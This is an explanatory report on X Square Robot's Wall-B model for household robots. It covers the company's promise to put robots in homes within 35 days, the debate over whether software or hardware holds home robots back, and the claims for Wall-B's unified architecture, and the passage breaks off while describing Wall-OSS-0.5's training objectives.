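# X Square Robot's Wall-B model and its plan to put robots in homes

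## What X Square Robot announced in April 2026

X Square Robot is a company in Shenzhen, China, that builds robots and the AI that controls them. On 21 April 2026, at a launch event in Beijing, it presented Wall-B, an AI model for robots that do housework, and promised that robots running it would enter ordinary households within 35 days. The event's theme was "Born to Bot, Bot to Family", according to the company's press release two days later (X Square Robot, 2026).

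The demonstrations were modest. Aaj TV's *After running and dancing, Chinese robot firms target household chores* (2026) describes machines slowly picking up litter and sorting bouquets, in an industry that more often shows off robots that sprint and do flips. *对话自变量CEO王潜* (赵, 2026), a report and interview for the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the litter-picking in more detail. Wang Qian, the company's chief executive, dropped a ball of paper during his speech, and a white two-armed robot on wheels came onto the stage with a bin in one arm and picked up the paper with the other. Elsewhere at the event, a robot arranged flowers whose stems kept shifting and at times disappeared from its view. X Square Robot said that the machine adjusted its grip as it went and followed no pre-set path. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or failures, so they show only that the robots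 could do these tasks at least once in front of an audience, not how often they succeed.

### The 35-day promise

环球网's *直面家庭场景考题,自变量发布新一代自研具身智能基础模型WALL-B* (2026) reported that the company set the date at 25 May. That is the thirty-fifth day if the launch counts as the first. "This is a countdown, not a concept," Wang Qian said, according to Yu's *NEWS WRAP*.

According to *X Square Robot recruiting families to trial their humanoid* (Li, 2026), the company invited families to apply through a form on the front page of its website, with questions about whether the home had a pet, whether it was easy to move around in, how big the rooms were and what the applicant expected of the robot. The company did not reveal how it would choose among applicants. The answers could help it prepare for difficult homes, but they would also let it pick easy ones, and good results from large, tidy flats without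 pets would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in other homes.

The meaning of "entering homes" is also less clear than the date. Li described a trial in selected households. Wang Qian, in the interview with 赵 and other reporters, described a paid service that anyone could order through the app of 58.com, a Chinese services platform, and insisted that it was a commercial service, not an experiment. Aaj TV reported that the new model would go into the company's existing home-cleaning robots in late May. The slogan covered both robots that visit to clean and robots that stay with a family. On 29 April a vice president, Zhang Luncheng, repeated the promise at a press conference for a Shenzhen trade fair. *AI moves from cloud to edge at Shenzhen's global terminal expo* (Liu, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "new-generation robot" running Wall-B would enter a "first batch of homes"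 by the end of May, which he called the first large-scale deployment of robots in complex consumer environments. He gave no number for "batch" or "large-scale". When reporters asked how many homes the company aimed to reach in the coming years, Wang Qian said it had no specific target.

Reporters also asked what the robots would be able to do in May. Wang Qian answered that, in theory, they would be able to do everything people asked within their physical reach. He added that they would not work fully autonomously, and that people would supervise remotely and take over when necessary. That May, the company began the X Family Member Program, in which a robot stays with a household for up to a month.

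### The company

Wang Qian founded X Square Robot in December 2023, a date that Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives. Its Chinese name, 自变量, means "independent variable", the x of a school equation. A profile from Phoenix, 凤凰网's *还没大规模赚钱，估值先上200亿，自变量为何急着秘密上市？* (2026), fills in the biographies. Wang Qian, born in 1988, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and took a doctorate at the University of Southern California, where he worked on robot learning and on how people and robots interact. He then started an investment fund in the United States that used AI to trade, and closed it at the end of 2023 to return to China. The profile credits him with being among the first researchers anywhere to build "attention" into neural networks. (Attention is a method by which a network weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others, and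 today's large language models depend on it.)

Wang Hao, the co-founder and chief technology officer, holds a doctorate in computational physics from Peking University. Before X Square Robot, he led algorithm work for a large-model team at the IDEA research institute, where he directed the development of Taiyi, an open model for images and text. Neither founder's background is mainly in building machines, which fits Wang Qian's description of the firm to reporters as closer to companies that make language models than to those whose robots run marathons.

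Four of China's largest technology companies have invested in X Square Robot. *自变量机器人两个月完成四轮融资并交割* (杨, 2026) lists them in order of funding round: the delivery company Meituan, the e-commerce group Alibaba, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi. X Square Robot announced Xiaomi's round at about the time of the launch.

### Models and machines

Wall-B is software, but several news reports use the name for the robot itself. Jungco (2026), in *China's Wall-B Robot Can Pick Up Trash*, treats Wall-B as the name of the machine on stage, and four months later Newsgd's *Guangdong-developed robot picks up a dropped bottle at WRC* (2026) still described a "WALL-B robot" that crouched to hand a child a drink. The distinction matters in practice because better software fixes only some problems. A better model might stop a robot from putting the slippers in the kitchen, which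 a better arm would not, but it won't help a robot that can't fit down a corridor.

The models are named after Great Wall, the company's name for the family. WALL-A came first, at the end of 2024. The company's entry in the World Robot Conference's exhibitors' list, *X Square Robot*, describes it as a single system that turns sensor readings and spoken or written instructions into movement. WALL-AS was the next model used in homes. Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches First World Unified Model* reports that robots running WALL-AS worked alongside human cleaners in the 58.com service before Wall-B appeared, so any experience from those first visits is with WALL-AS. Li calls Wall-B an upgraded version of WALL-A, but Wang Qian presented it as a complete rewrite of the architecture, trained from scratch.

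From 赵's description, the white robot at the Wall-B launch could have been either the Quanta X1 Pro or the Quanta X2. The X1 Pro has two arms on a wheeled base. The X2 looks more like a person but also rolls on wheels. 李 (2025) reported in *具身智能元年* that the X2 was first shown at a Beijing robot fair in August 2025 and has up to 62 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can move. At the same fair, WALL-A controlled both a robot that filled scented sachets for visitors and the arms that turned over parcels, which illustrates how one model can control different robots.

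### How a learned robot controller works

A traditional factory robot moves its arm to positions an engineer has programmed, thousands of times. This fails in a kitchen, where a cup may be in a different place each time. Instead of a list of positions, a learned controller uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) are set during training.

Suppose somebody asks a robot to put a cup in the sink. The network takes in the instruction along with camera images of the room, and outputs numbers that control the motors for the arms, grippers and wheels. After the motors move, the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats.

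Most such networks do not predict one tiny movement at a time. They predict a short run of movements in one go, an action chunk. The technical paper on a later X Square model, *WALL-WM* (2026), describes the usual arrangement as chunks of fixed length that depend on the current observation and the instruction. In symbols, with o for what the cameras see now, ℓ for the instruction and k for the length of the chunk:

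(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = f(o, ℓ)

Here f is the network and each a is one small movement. If the robot makes 20 movements a second and k is 10, a chunk lasts half a second. Chunks make motion smoother and require fewer calculations. But if the cup slips just after a chunk begins, a robot that finishes the chunk before looking again will keep closing its gripper on air. The chunk length is also fixed regardless of the task, so a chunk may end halfway through a grasp. *WALL-WM* aims to fix this second problem.

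Training uses recorded demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and makes it pick up the cup, while a computer stores each camera image next to the movement that the person chose. Training then adjusts the parameters until the network's predicted movements come close to the recorded ones. There are cheaper ways to collect such recordings. 止戈见闻, in *自变量机器人入局家务，家用具身智能迎来破晓时刻？*, reports that X Square Robot also has people wear exoskeletons, or work with recording devices that need no robot at all. (Teleoperation can also serve to get a job done, with nobody learning anything. Remote intervention is narrower: a person steps in when a robot that otherwise works by itself gets stuck.)

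A foundation model is a single large network that learns from many tasks and many kinds of data and that its makers mean to reuse, rather than a separate network for each kind of object, such as cups, shirts or shoes. "Embodied" means that the model controls a physical machine. Many of these models are built from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text. A VLM can recognise the cup and interpret the request to move it. But as the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) points out in *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026), it may not be able to work out where to touch the cup, how hard to grip it or what to do after a failed grasp. Engineers therefore train it further on robot movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and outputs action chunks.

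A zero-shot test gives the robot a task it was not specifically trained for, such as moving a cup to the sink when its demonstrations covered only shoes and laundry. The idea also had a looser sense at the launch, where Wang Hao told reporters that the company's robots generalise in that they can handle the same kind of task in different homes. Moving a familiar kind of cup in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard, but it is a weaker achievement than doing an unfamiliar task.

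### What the company claimed

环球网 and Gasgoo give the fullest accounts of the technical claims, and Aaj TV reports most of the others. X Square Robot claimed that:

- The bodies of home robots are largely ready, and the "brain" has not caught up.
- Wall-B is the first model with a World Unified Model architecture, which trains vision, language, action and physical prediction together in one network from the start.
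- The training data included sound and touch as well as images, language and movement.
- The model has a built-in sense of the robot's height, width and reach, and can judge whether the robot will fit through a gap without constantly watching its whole body.
- It can predict the effects of gravity, inertia and friction, so that a robot that sees a plate hanging half over the edge of a table can act before the plate falls.
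- Because physics is the same in every home, the model needs no retraining for each new one.
- When a robot fails, it changes its approach and tries again, and a success goes directly into the model's parameters without any work by engineers.
- Data from more than 100 real households, with their pets and clutter, improved the model's performance.
- Raw camera images never leave the robot, which switches on only after the user presses a consent button.
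- Household labour equals roughly 20% of GDP, and so in theory does the market.

Wang Qian acknowledged that a robot might put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think", and that an employee would step in remotely when it could not finish. He also said that no robot in the world could yet tidy up without remote control after an ordinary family morning, with slippers missing, dishes unwashed and a glass of water knocked over by the cat.

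### The public record on Wall-B

The launch left out most of the technical details an engineer would want. According to Li, Wang Qian promised them for 27 April, at a conference in Shenzhen where Guangdong province was to bring AI companies together with possible customers. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong hosts first AI application matchmaking conference in Shenzhen* (2026) reports 23 AI applications from more than ten sectors at the event and names several, including an inspection robot and a hospital model for critical care. It doesn't mention X Square Robot or Wall-B, though the conference's exhibition area or its compilation of more than 400 case studies may have included something about Wall-B. Zhang Luncheng's quoted remarks two days later gave a date but no technical details.

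Any details the company may have presented that day do not appear in the dated list of models and research tools on its website. In late November 2026, the list had nine entries, from WALL-OSS, an openly published model from September 2025, to a simulated test for robot controllers from October 2026. Wall-B was not on the list, and the same page still presented WALL-A as the company's main model.

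The launch materials also omit a parameter count, the hours of recorded data and any score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The closest they come to a dataset size is the figure of more than 100 households, which could mean an hour of recording in each home or a month. A reporter asked Wang Hao how much data the company had collected, noting that some in the industry regard 10,000 recordings as a threshold for zero-shot ability. He replied that the company judges household data by the variety, length and complexity of the tasks and does not count recordings. That is reasonable, because 10,000 recordings of one cup would teach a robot very little, but he gave no figures for variety or length, which can also be measured.

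The company has published a good deal about its other models, but this doesn't fill the gap, because they differ from Wall-B in the respect that the company calls decisive. Wang Qian told reporters that building on an existing VLM or video generator is a mistake, and that Wall-B avoids it by training from scratch. WALL-WM, which the company released with its code five weeks after the launch, takes its video component from an existing text-to-video model called Wan (X Square Robot, 2026), so its good results can't count as evidence for training from scratch.

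The same caution applies to the company's best published numbers, which are for WALL-OSS-1.0, a model it released in November 2026. According to company figures relayed by 爱范儿, the model achieved 55.1% zero-shot success in an open-ended test on real robots. In another real-robot test, its overall score was 70.8% higher than that of π0.5, a well-known American VLA, although only π0.5 had been trained for the specific tasks. Outside researchers can apply to use the WALL-OSS-1.0 models over the internet, but the company's list of models and tools includes no such access to Wall-B.

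## Whether software or hardware holds home robots back

"The bottleneck for robots today is not the physical body, but intelligence," Wang Qian said at the launch, according to Li. If he is right, a better model could make useful helpers out of machines that already exist. If he is wrong, even an excellent model would be stuck in a body that can't do the washing-up. His argument, pieced together from the accounts of Li, Aaj TV and Jungco, runs as follows:

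- Legs, dexterous hands and force-controlled joints (joints that regulate how hard they push as well as where they go) are already good enough.
- Running is comparatively easy, because a running robot mainly contends with gravity, which stays constant.
- Handling objects is hard, because an error of 0.1 mm can ruin the whole task.
- A factory robot repeats one action 10,000 times in identical conditions, while a home may need 10,000 different actions, each in a different setting.
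- Therefore robots lack intelligence, and their bodies are not the problem.

The points about running, precision and variety show only that housework is hard, and robots might need better hands as much as better software to do it. The conclusion that software holds them back depends almost entirely on the claim that their bodies are good enough, and the accounts of the launch include no measurements to support that claim.

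### Telling brain from body

Hardware can be defined as anything the company could change only by shipping a new part, such as motors, gears, hands, wheels, cameras and touch sensors. The brain is then anything a download could change, which includes the neural network and the rest of the control code.

The computer that runs the network falls between the two, but it belongs more with the brain, because a slow computer makes a robot slow to react however good its hands are. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, make a four-legged robot walk by sending it commands 50 times a second. The robot kept going for only five seconds because the model could not compute its answers fast enough.

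These definitions make it possible to test whether software or hardware is the bottleneck, but only for one chore at a time. Software is the bottleneck for folding a shirt if a better program could fold it with the same robot body, and hardware is the bottleneck if no program could. Researchers can test this by keeping the robot and either changing the model or putting a person at the controls.

### Running, precision and variety

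Wang Qian's point about running is mostly right. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, put language models in control of a simulated humanoid. Every model walked it to the goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. Evidence about walking gives little support to X Square Robot's own case, though, because its Quanta X1 Pro and X2 both move on wheels.

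Moving the body also gets harder when the robot has to pick something up at the same time. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports July 2026 results for Apollo, a humanoid running a Google DeepMind model. Apollo succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor, where slippers and toys tend to be.

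Some chores need precision of 0.1 mm, but others need far less. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to within about 1 to 3 cm. Holson considers that enough for folding towels and T-shirts. Fitting one object snugly into another takes more precision. In tests that 机器之心 reports, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

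Where a chore really does need 0.1 mm, that is awkward for the claim that the body is ready. Suppose a robot's hand is 700 mm from its shoulder. A small error θ in the shoulder's angle, measured in radians, moves the hand by about

700 mm × θ

so keeping the hand within 0.1 mm means keeping the shoulder within about 0.00014 radians, or 0.008 degrees, before any other joint adds its own error. A camera can help to correct the aim, but if its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 cm of worktop, each pixel spans about 0.3 mm. People don't place a key in a lock to within 0.1 mm by eye either. They get it roughly right, push gently and feel for the slot. A robot could learn to do the same, but it would need some way to sense the contact.

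The contrast between factories and homes also bears on both software and hardware. Wang Qian uses it to argue that a home robot must carry out actions nobody has trained it for, which is a software problem. But factories also simplify the hand's job, because an engineer can choose a gripper to suit the part. Brooks notes that one German supplier, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of the simplest type, which has two parallel fingers that open and close. A home robot has to handle wine glasses, bin bags and wet socks with the same hands.

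### Changing the model and keeping the robot

The best evidence for Wang Qian's view comes from tests in which the robot stayed the same and the software improved. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs the Ember-0 benchmark, in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts (about 94), and two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% (about 198). With 480 attempts per model, that increase is too large to put down to luck.

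The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done on this benchmark before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. The new model's success shows that the grippers were not to blame for those failures, although that would have been a reasonable guess beforehand.

Vasily Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports a similar comparison by Toloka, a data company. On one two-armed robot, conventional control software succeeded in 30% of attempts at a test that involved selecting the right object, while GPT-6 Astra, working directly from camera images, succeeded in 90%. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. So a capable model can do badly when the software between it and the motors is too restrictive.

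Good software can also make up for cheap hardware. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave Astra a robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds the results were, in his words, "astonishingly good". The arm costs about $150, according to 机器之心. Painting suits such an arm, though, because every mistake is visible on camera and nothing breaks if the brush presses a little too hard.

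These results don't show which part of the software is weak. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* covers a simulated contest in which four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to grab the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so the problem had been the model's missing knowledge rather than the hands.

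### Putting a person at the controls

Teleoperation is a more direct test. If a skilled person can do a chore through the robot's cameras, arms and hands, the hardware is good enough for that chore and the robot lacks the software.

The demonstrations that people record for training already provide much of this evidence. Operators typically repeat a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, according to Holson. Every successful recording proves that the robot's arms and hands can do that activity. If a robot trained this way to fold towels fails to fold one, its arms are rarely the cause. So Wang Qian is probably right about towels, T-shirts and similar jobs.

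Holson also lists the method's limits. Operators get no force feedback at the wrists, so they can't feel how hard the robot is pushing. They struggle to do much more with the fingers than open and close them, and they have no sense of touch through the robot's hands. Holson has proposed fifteen challenges that Brooks says any eight-year-old could meet. In one, the robot must hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

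This is an experienced roboticist's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment in which the same people attempt the same chores with their own hands and then with a robot's. Failure under teleoperation is also harder to interpret than success, because the robot may have a force sensor whose readings a network could use but the operator never receives. Success can mislead too, because operators often watch the robot and the objects directly, as Brooks points out. In that case, success is evidence that the robot's arms are good enough, but not that its cameras are.

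X Square Robot could run this check on its own machines, because its employees take over remotely when a robot can't finish a job. Wang Qian's diagnosis fits his own product if those employees usually complete the chore, since that would show the robot's body is adequate, but not if they often give up and ask someone in the room to help. The launch accounts describe the arrangement but don't report how often either happens.

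AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) supports him on a single chore. It describes a Quanta X1 Pro folding a pair of trousers with its two claws in a customer's home. The robot took several minutes, but this shows that simple claws can do the job.

Some obstacles would stop the robot no matter who or what controlled it. A wheeled base may not get over a raised threshold, and a cable on the floor can catch in its wheels. A hand with exposed electronics can't go into a sink full of water. AFP mentions that an engineer helped the X1 Pro into the flat but doesn't say why. A capable model can steer around a cable or ask someone to move it, but working in water requires a sealed hand.

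### The missing sense of touch

Brooks makes the fullest case against Wang Qian's view of hands. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). He has a stake in the debate, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather back humanoids, but he has also built and sold robot hands for years.

Brooks writes that researchers have been trying for more than 65 years to get robot arms and hands to handle objects. By 1961, Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant robot hand. Engineers have since built many hands with jointed, human-like fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work. Brooks adds that such hands may do one task well in a video but do badly at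 anything else.

Brooks's second objection is to training robots on videos of people using their hands, as Figure and Tesla, two American makers of humanoids, plan to do. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when a wet glass starts to slip. Supporters of the plan point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks that learned from huge amounts of data overtook hand-designed methods. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields put the data into a form based on human perception before training the networks. For speech, they cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands. Robots that learn from video have no touch data to prepare in this way.

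If he is right, brain and body are harder to separate than Wang Qian's slogan suggests. Without good touch sensors, nobody can record the data a network needs to learn to use touch, so what looked like a software failure would have a hardware cause. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, also declined to pick a side when he spoke to AFP. He said companies are working on both better hands and "autonomy for hands", and "we don't have that yet".

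Defenders of the software view can answer that learning makes up for poor sensing, as with the knot and the T-shirt. In the RoboColiseum tests that 新智元 reports, the model still worked with less information, though less well. When the researchers removed depth information from its input, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. Removing feedback on how far each movement had missed its target caused the same drop and raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6.

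Better software can compensate only so far, because the network computes each action chunk, f(o, ℓ), from the observation o and the instruction ℓ. If the robot has only a camera, and a firm grip and a slipping grip look identical to it, then o is the same in both cases and so is the output, however large the network and however long its training. The robot can sometimes get around this by gathering more information, such as by lifting the glass a centimetre to check whether it comes along, or by estimating force from the current its motors draw. These methods work well for a towel, whose state is visible and which survives a mistake, but less well for a thin glass or a button hidden under the robot's fingers.

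Humanoid Guide reports that in Google DeepMind's July results, Apollo, fitted with a dexterous hand called SharpaWave, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. The hand can evidently hold and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. Better touch or better software might close the gap, and the two bulb scores don't show which. The results also don't settle the dispute over dexterity. Brooks had written that no human-like hand had shown much of it, and the 92% score is more than he allowed for, but it doesn't show whether the fingers would last a year of daily use.

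### Robot control in late 2026

Google DeepMind released its next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Carolina Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Its best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that an Apollo 2 humanoid there picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

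That is strong evidence that a humanoid can do useful handling work outside a laboratory, but weak evidence about homes, because the robot worked in the factory conditions that Wang Qian contrasts with them, with rigid parts, known bins and the same job all day. The robot also had a few weeks of additional training for the job, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The company has not disclosed the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving.

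Even a robot with a 96% chance of success with each object would have only about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of tidying 20 objects in a living room without a failure. A dropped sock hardly matters, since the robot can pick it up again, but a dropped glass may break.

The laboratory tests of the same model are more informative about housework. They covered more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 gives success rates for several of them, next to those of an earlier model:

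| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

If both models used the same hands, as a fair comparison requires, then software alone made several previously impossible chores possible. That strongly supports Wang Qian's case. But although Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page advertises "human-level dexterity", the model failed to fold trousers six times out of ten, far more often than a person would.

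The Artificial Analysis test, published two weeks later, has more home-like tasks but runs entirely in simulation. Each language model controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

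Astra's 61 successes are remarkable for a language model working through code that it writes itself, but the score is too high to use as a forecast for housework. Thirty of the successes came from perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The dishwasher task involved moving one dish from a table to the rack, and all the models together managed it in five of 90 episodes. The test can't reveal most hardware problems, because a simulated robot never wears out a gear or gets water in its wrist. It also doesn't prove that software caused the failures with dishes and laundry, since the virtual hands may be poorly suited to plates. Having a person control the same hands in the same rooms could show whether the hands were the problem.

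The software is improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks, where Wang Qian's 0.1 mm matters most, also jumped after a year of no measurable progress. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80% success rate is also a low standard for handling anything breakable. But performance improved far faster than anyone redesigns a hand, which suggests that software was holding robots back on many of these tasks, and that the limits of the hands will become easier to see as the software improves.

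## Training one network for vision, language and action

X Square Robot says Wall-B's architecture, the World Unified Model (WUM), learns vision, hearing, touch, language, action and physical prediction together in one network. In its launch release, the company contrasted this with modular systems that train perception, language and control separately.

The company also says it trained Wall-B from scratch, meaning that the parameters began as random numbers. Most robot models start from the parameters of a VLM. Wang Hao, the chief technology officer, compared the company's approach to infancy, since babies don't learn to see, move and communicate in separate stages. The comparison explains the idea but is weak evidence for it, because a network might learn well in separate stages even if babies don't.

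### The comparison with Apple's shared memory

Wang Hao's main argument, as 环球网 reports it, is that a VLA's vision, language and action modules work separately and lose information with every transfer between them. He compared a VLA to Macs before Apple's M1 chip, which kept the main processor, the graphics processor and the memory apart and were slowed by moving data between them. With the M1, Apple let all the processors share one pool of memory. In a VLA, he argued, only a blurry summary of the detail in the camera images reaches the action module.

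The comparison works for delay but not for loss. Copying a photo from one memory to another takes time, but the copy is exact. Neural networks lose information for a different reason, which is that each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers and can drop details along the way. Suppose that the vision part of a network, v, turns a camera image o into a set of numbers z, and that the action part, g, turns z and the instruction ℓ into an action chunk:

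z = v(o)

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = g(z, ℓ)

If a vision network passes the same internal representation of a wet glass and a dry glass to the action network, the robot will grip both glasses the same way. Merging the two networks doesn't remove the internal representation, because a single network also has middle layers. It matters more whether training can change the vision part when a grip turns out to be wrong.

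### Native proprioception

X Square Robot calls the model's built-in sense of the robot's size and reach "native proprioception", according to 环球网. Proprioception is the sense that lets people touch their noses with their eyes shut. Robots usually have sensors that measure the angle of each joint, and a program combines those angles with the known lengths of the arm to work out where the hand is. X Square Robot claims that Wall-B has a sense of the whole body's size that does not depend on many external sensors. Wang Hao said that even many animals lack this.

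A network could plausibly learn a robot's width from enough recordings of that robot passing through doorways, because the width hardly changes. But a VLA could learn it from the same recordings, and an engineer could type it into a navigation program. It is harder to cope when the body changes. A robot carrying a laundry basket is wider than it is in most of its recordings, and a longer gripper changes its reach. A good test would send the robot towards gaps a few centimetres wider and narrower than itself, first with empty hands and then with the basket. The accounts of the launch don't describe such a test.

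### Three designs

X Square Robot's publicity tends to merge two older designs into one and then contrast the result with Wall-B. It is clearer to keep all three apart:

- **Separately built modules.** One team trains a vision module to recognise objects, and another builds a controller that moves the arm. The vision module might pass on only "cup, 40 cm ahead, 10 cm to the left".
- **A VLA trained end to end on a pretrained VLM.** Engineers add a part that outputs movements to a VLM and then adjust the parameters of the whole network on robot recordings.
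- **Joint training from scratch.** All parameters start random, and the network learns from every kind of data at once. This is what X Square Robot claims for Wall-B.

The difference between the designs lies in how errors correct the network. During training, a program measures the error L between the predicted and recorded movements. It then works out, for every parameter, how a small change would affect that error. This quantity is the gradient, and the program shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. For a parameter w in the vision part, the calculation runs backwards from the movement (a) through the numbers in the middle (z):

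∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂w

With separately built modules, this chain breaks at z. If the robot keeps knocking the cup's handle because the vision module never outputs the handle's position, training the arm cannot fix the problem. Wang Hao's argument is strong against this design.

This argument is weaker against a VLA trained end to end, because the gradient carries errors in movement back into the vision part. If missing a handle causes such an error, the vision part can start to represent handles. The middle of the network also passes on thousands of numbers for each image, much more than a label and a position.

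In a June release, X Square Robot (2026) contrasted Wall-B with "modular VLA approaches" that connect separate components. That description doesn't fit the company's own earlier model, WALL-OSS. In September 2025, *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented WALL-OSS as an "end-to-end embodied foundation model", although it was built on a VLM. Other companies still train end-to-end models that start from pretrained ones. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a technical paper from November, describes a model for tabletop work that takes most of its parameters from a pretrained model and is then trained end to end for 500,000 steps on 256 graphics processors.

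The word "native" causes similar confusion. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Actions* that researchers use it for models with no separate vision module, for models trained on several kinds of data from the start, and for models that keep the format of their original training. A model can be native in one sense but not the others.

### Testing the hand-over

Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the blurry summary. Most VLAs pass each image through a vision encoder, a network trained beforehand to turn pictures into useful numbers. They built NEO-VLA, which has no such encoder and feeds small patches of the image almost directly into its main network. They compared it with two VLMs with encoders, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, and gave all three the same kind of action part and the same robot data. Each model made 2,000 attempts at LIBERO, a set of simulated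 tabletop tasks.

| Main network | Success when only the action part learns | Success when everything learns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (with encoder) | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3 (with encoder) | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| NEO-VLA (no encoder) | 90.9% | 95.3% |

NEO-VLA did better both times, which supports Wang Hao's suspicion of hand-overs. But its lead over Qwen3-VL shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 4.5 when training could change the whole network, as we would expect if end-to-end training repairs much of the damage hand-overs cause.

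Fan and colleagues then gave Qwen3-VL's action part direct access to the middle layers of the vision encoder, which should have helped if the encoder's final output had lost useful detail. Success fell from 79.5% to 64.9% when only the action part was trained, and barely changed, at 90.9%, when the whole model was trained. Lost detail was therefore probably not the main problem. Fan and colleagues think NEO-VLA's earlier training had put visual information into a form that the action part could use more easily. They also caution that the three models differ in earlier training and capacity, so the missing encoder may not explain the whole gap. NEO-VLA also wasn't trained from scratch, since it started from a pretrained language model.

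### Inside Wall-OSS-0.5

Wall-B is not open to inspection. The closest open model is Wall-OSS-0.5, which X Square Robot released in May 2026 as a successor to WALL-OSS. Anyone can download its parameters, and the *Wall-OSS-0.5* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists settings for dozens of kinds of robot. It is not a World Unified Model, and its results are not Wall-B's. According to the company's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a pretrained VLM with about 3 billion parameters, and has just over 4 billion parameters in total. It takes still images, an instruction and readings of the robot's own position as input, but not sound or touch.

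Most of the extra parameters belong to an "action expert", which generates the movements. The original VLM forms the backbone, which handles images, language and the robot's position. Each layer of the network contains part of both, and the action expert can use attention to draw on the backbone's results at every layer, not only the last. It outputs an action chunk covering one second. Each step in the chunk has 26 numbers, which set the position, rotation and grip of two hands, the speed of the base, the height of the body and the direction of the head.

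X Square Robot trained the network on three objectives at once:

- **Action-token prediction.** A separate program converts each recorded movement into a short series of codes, or tokens. The backbone learns to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word.
- **Multimodal prediction.** The backbone keeps practising on text and images, so that it doesn't forget what it knew. The company used about 90 million such examples and made 12 million of them from its robot recordings, for instance by asking the network to point to the object that the robot is about to pick up.
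- **Flow matching.** The action expert learns to generate the movements that the robot will carry out.

The total error that training tries to reduce is

L = L_flow + 0.01 × L_action + 0.01 × L_multimodal

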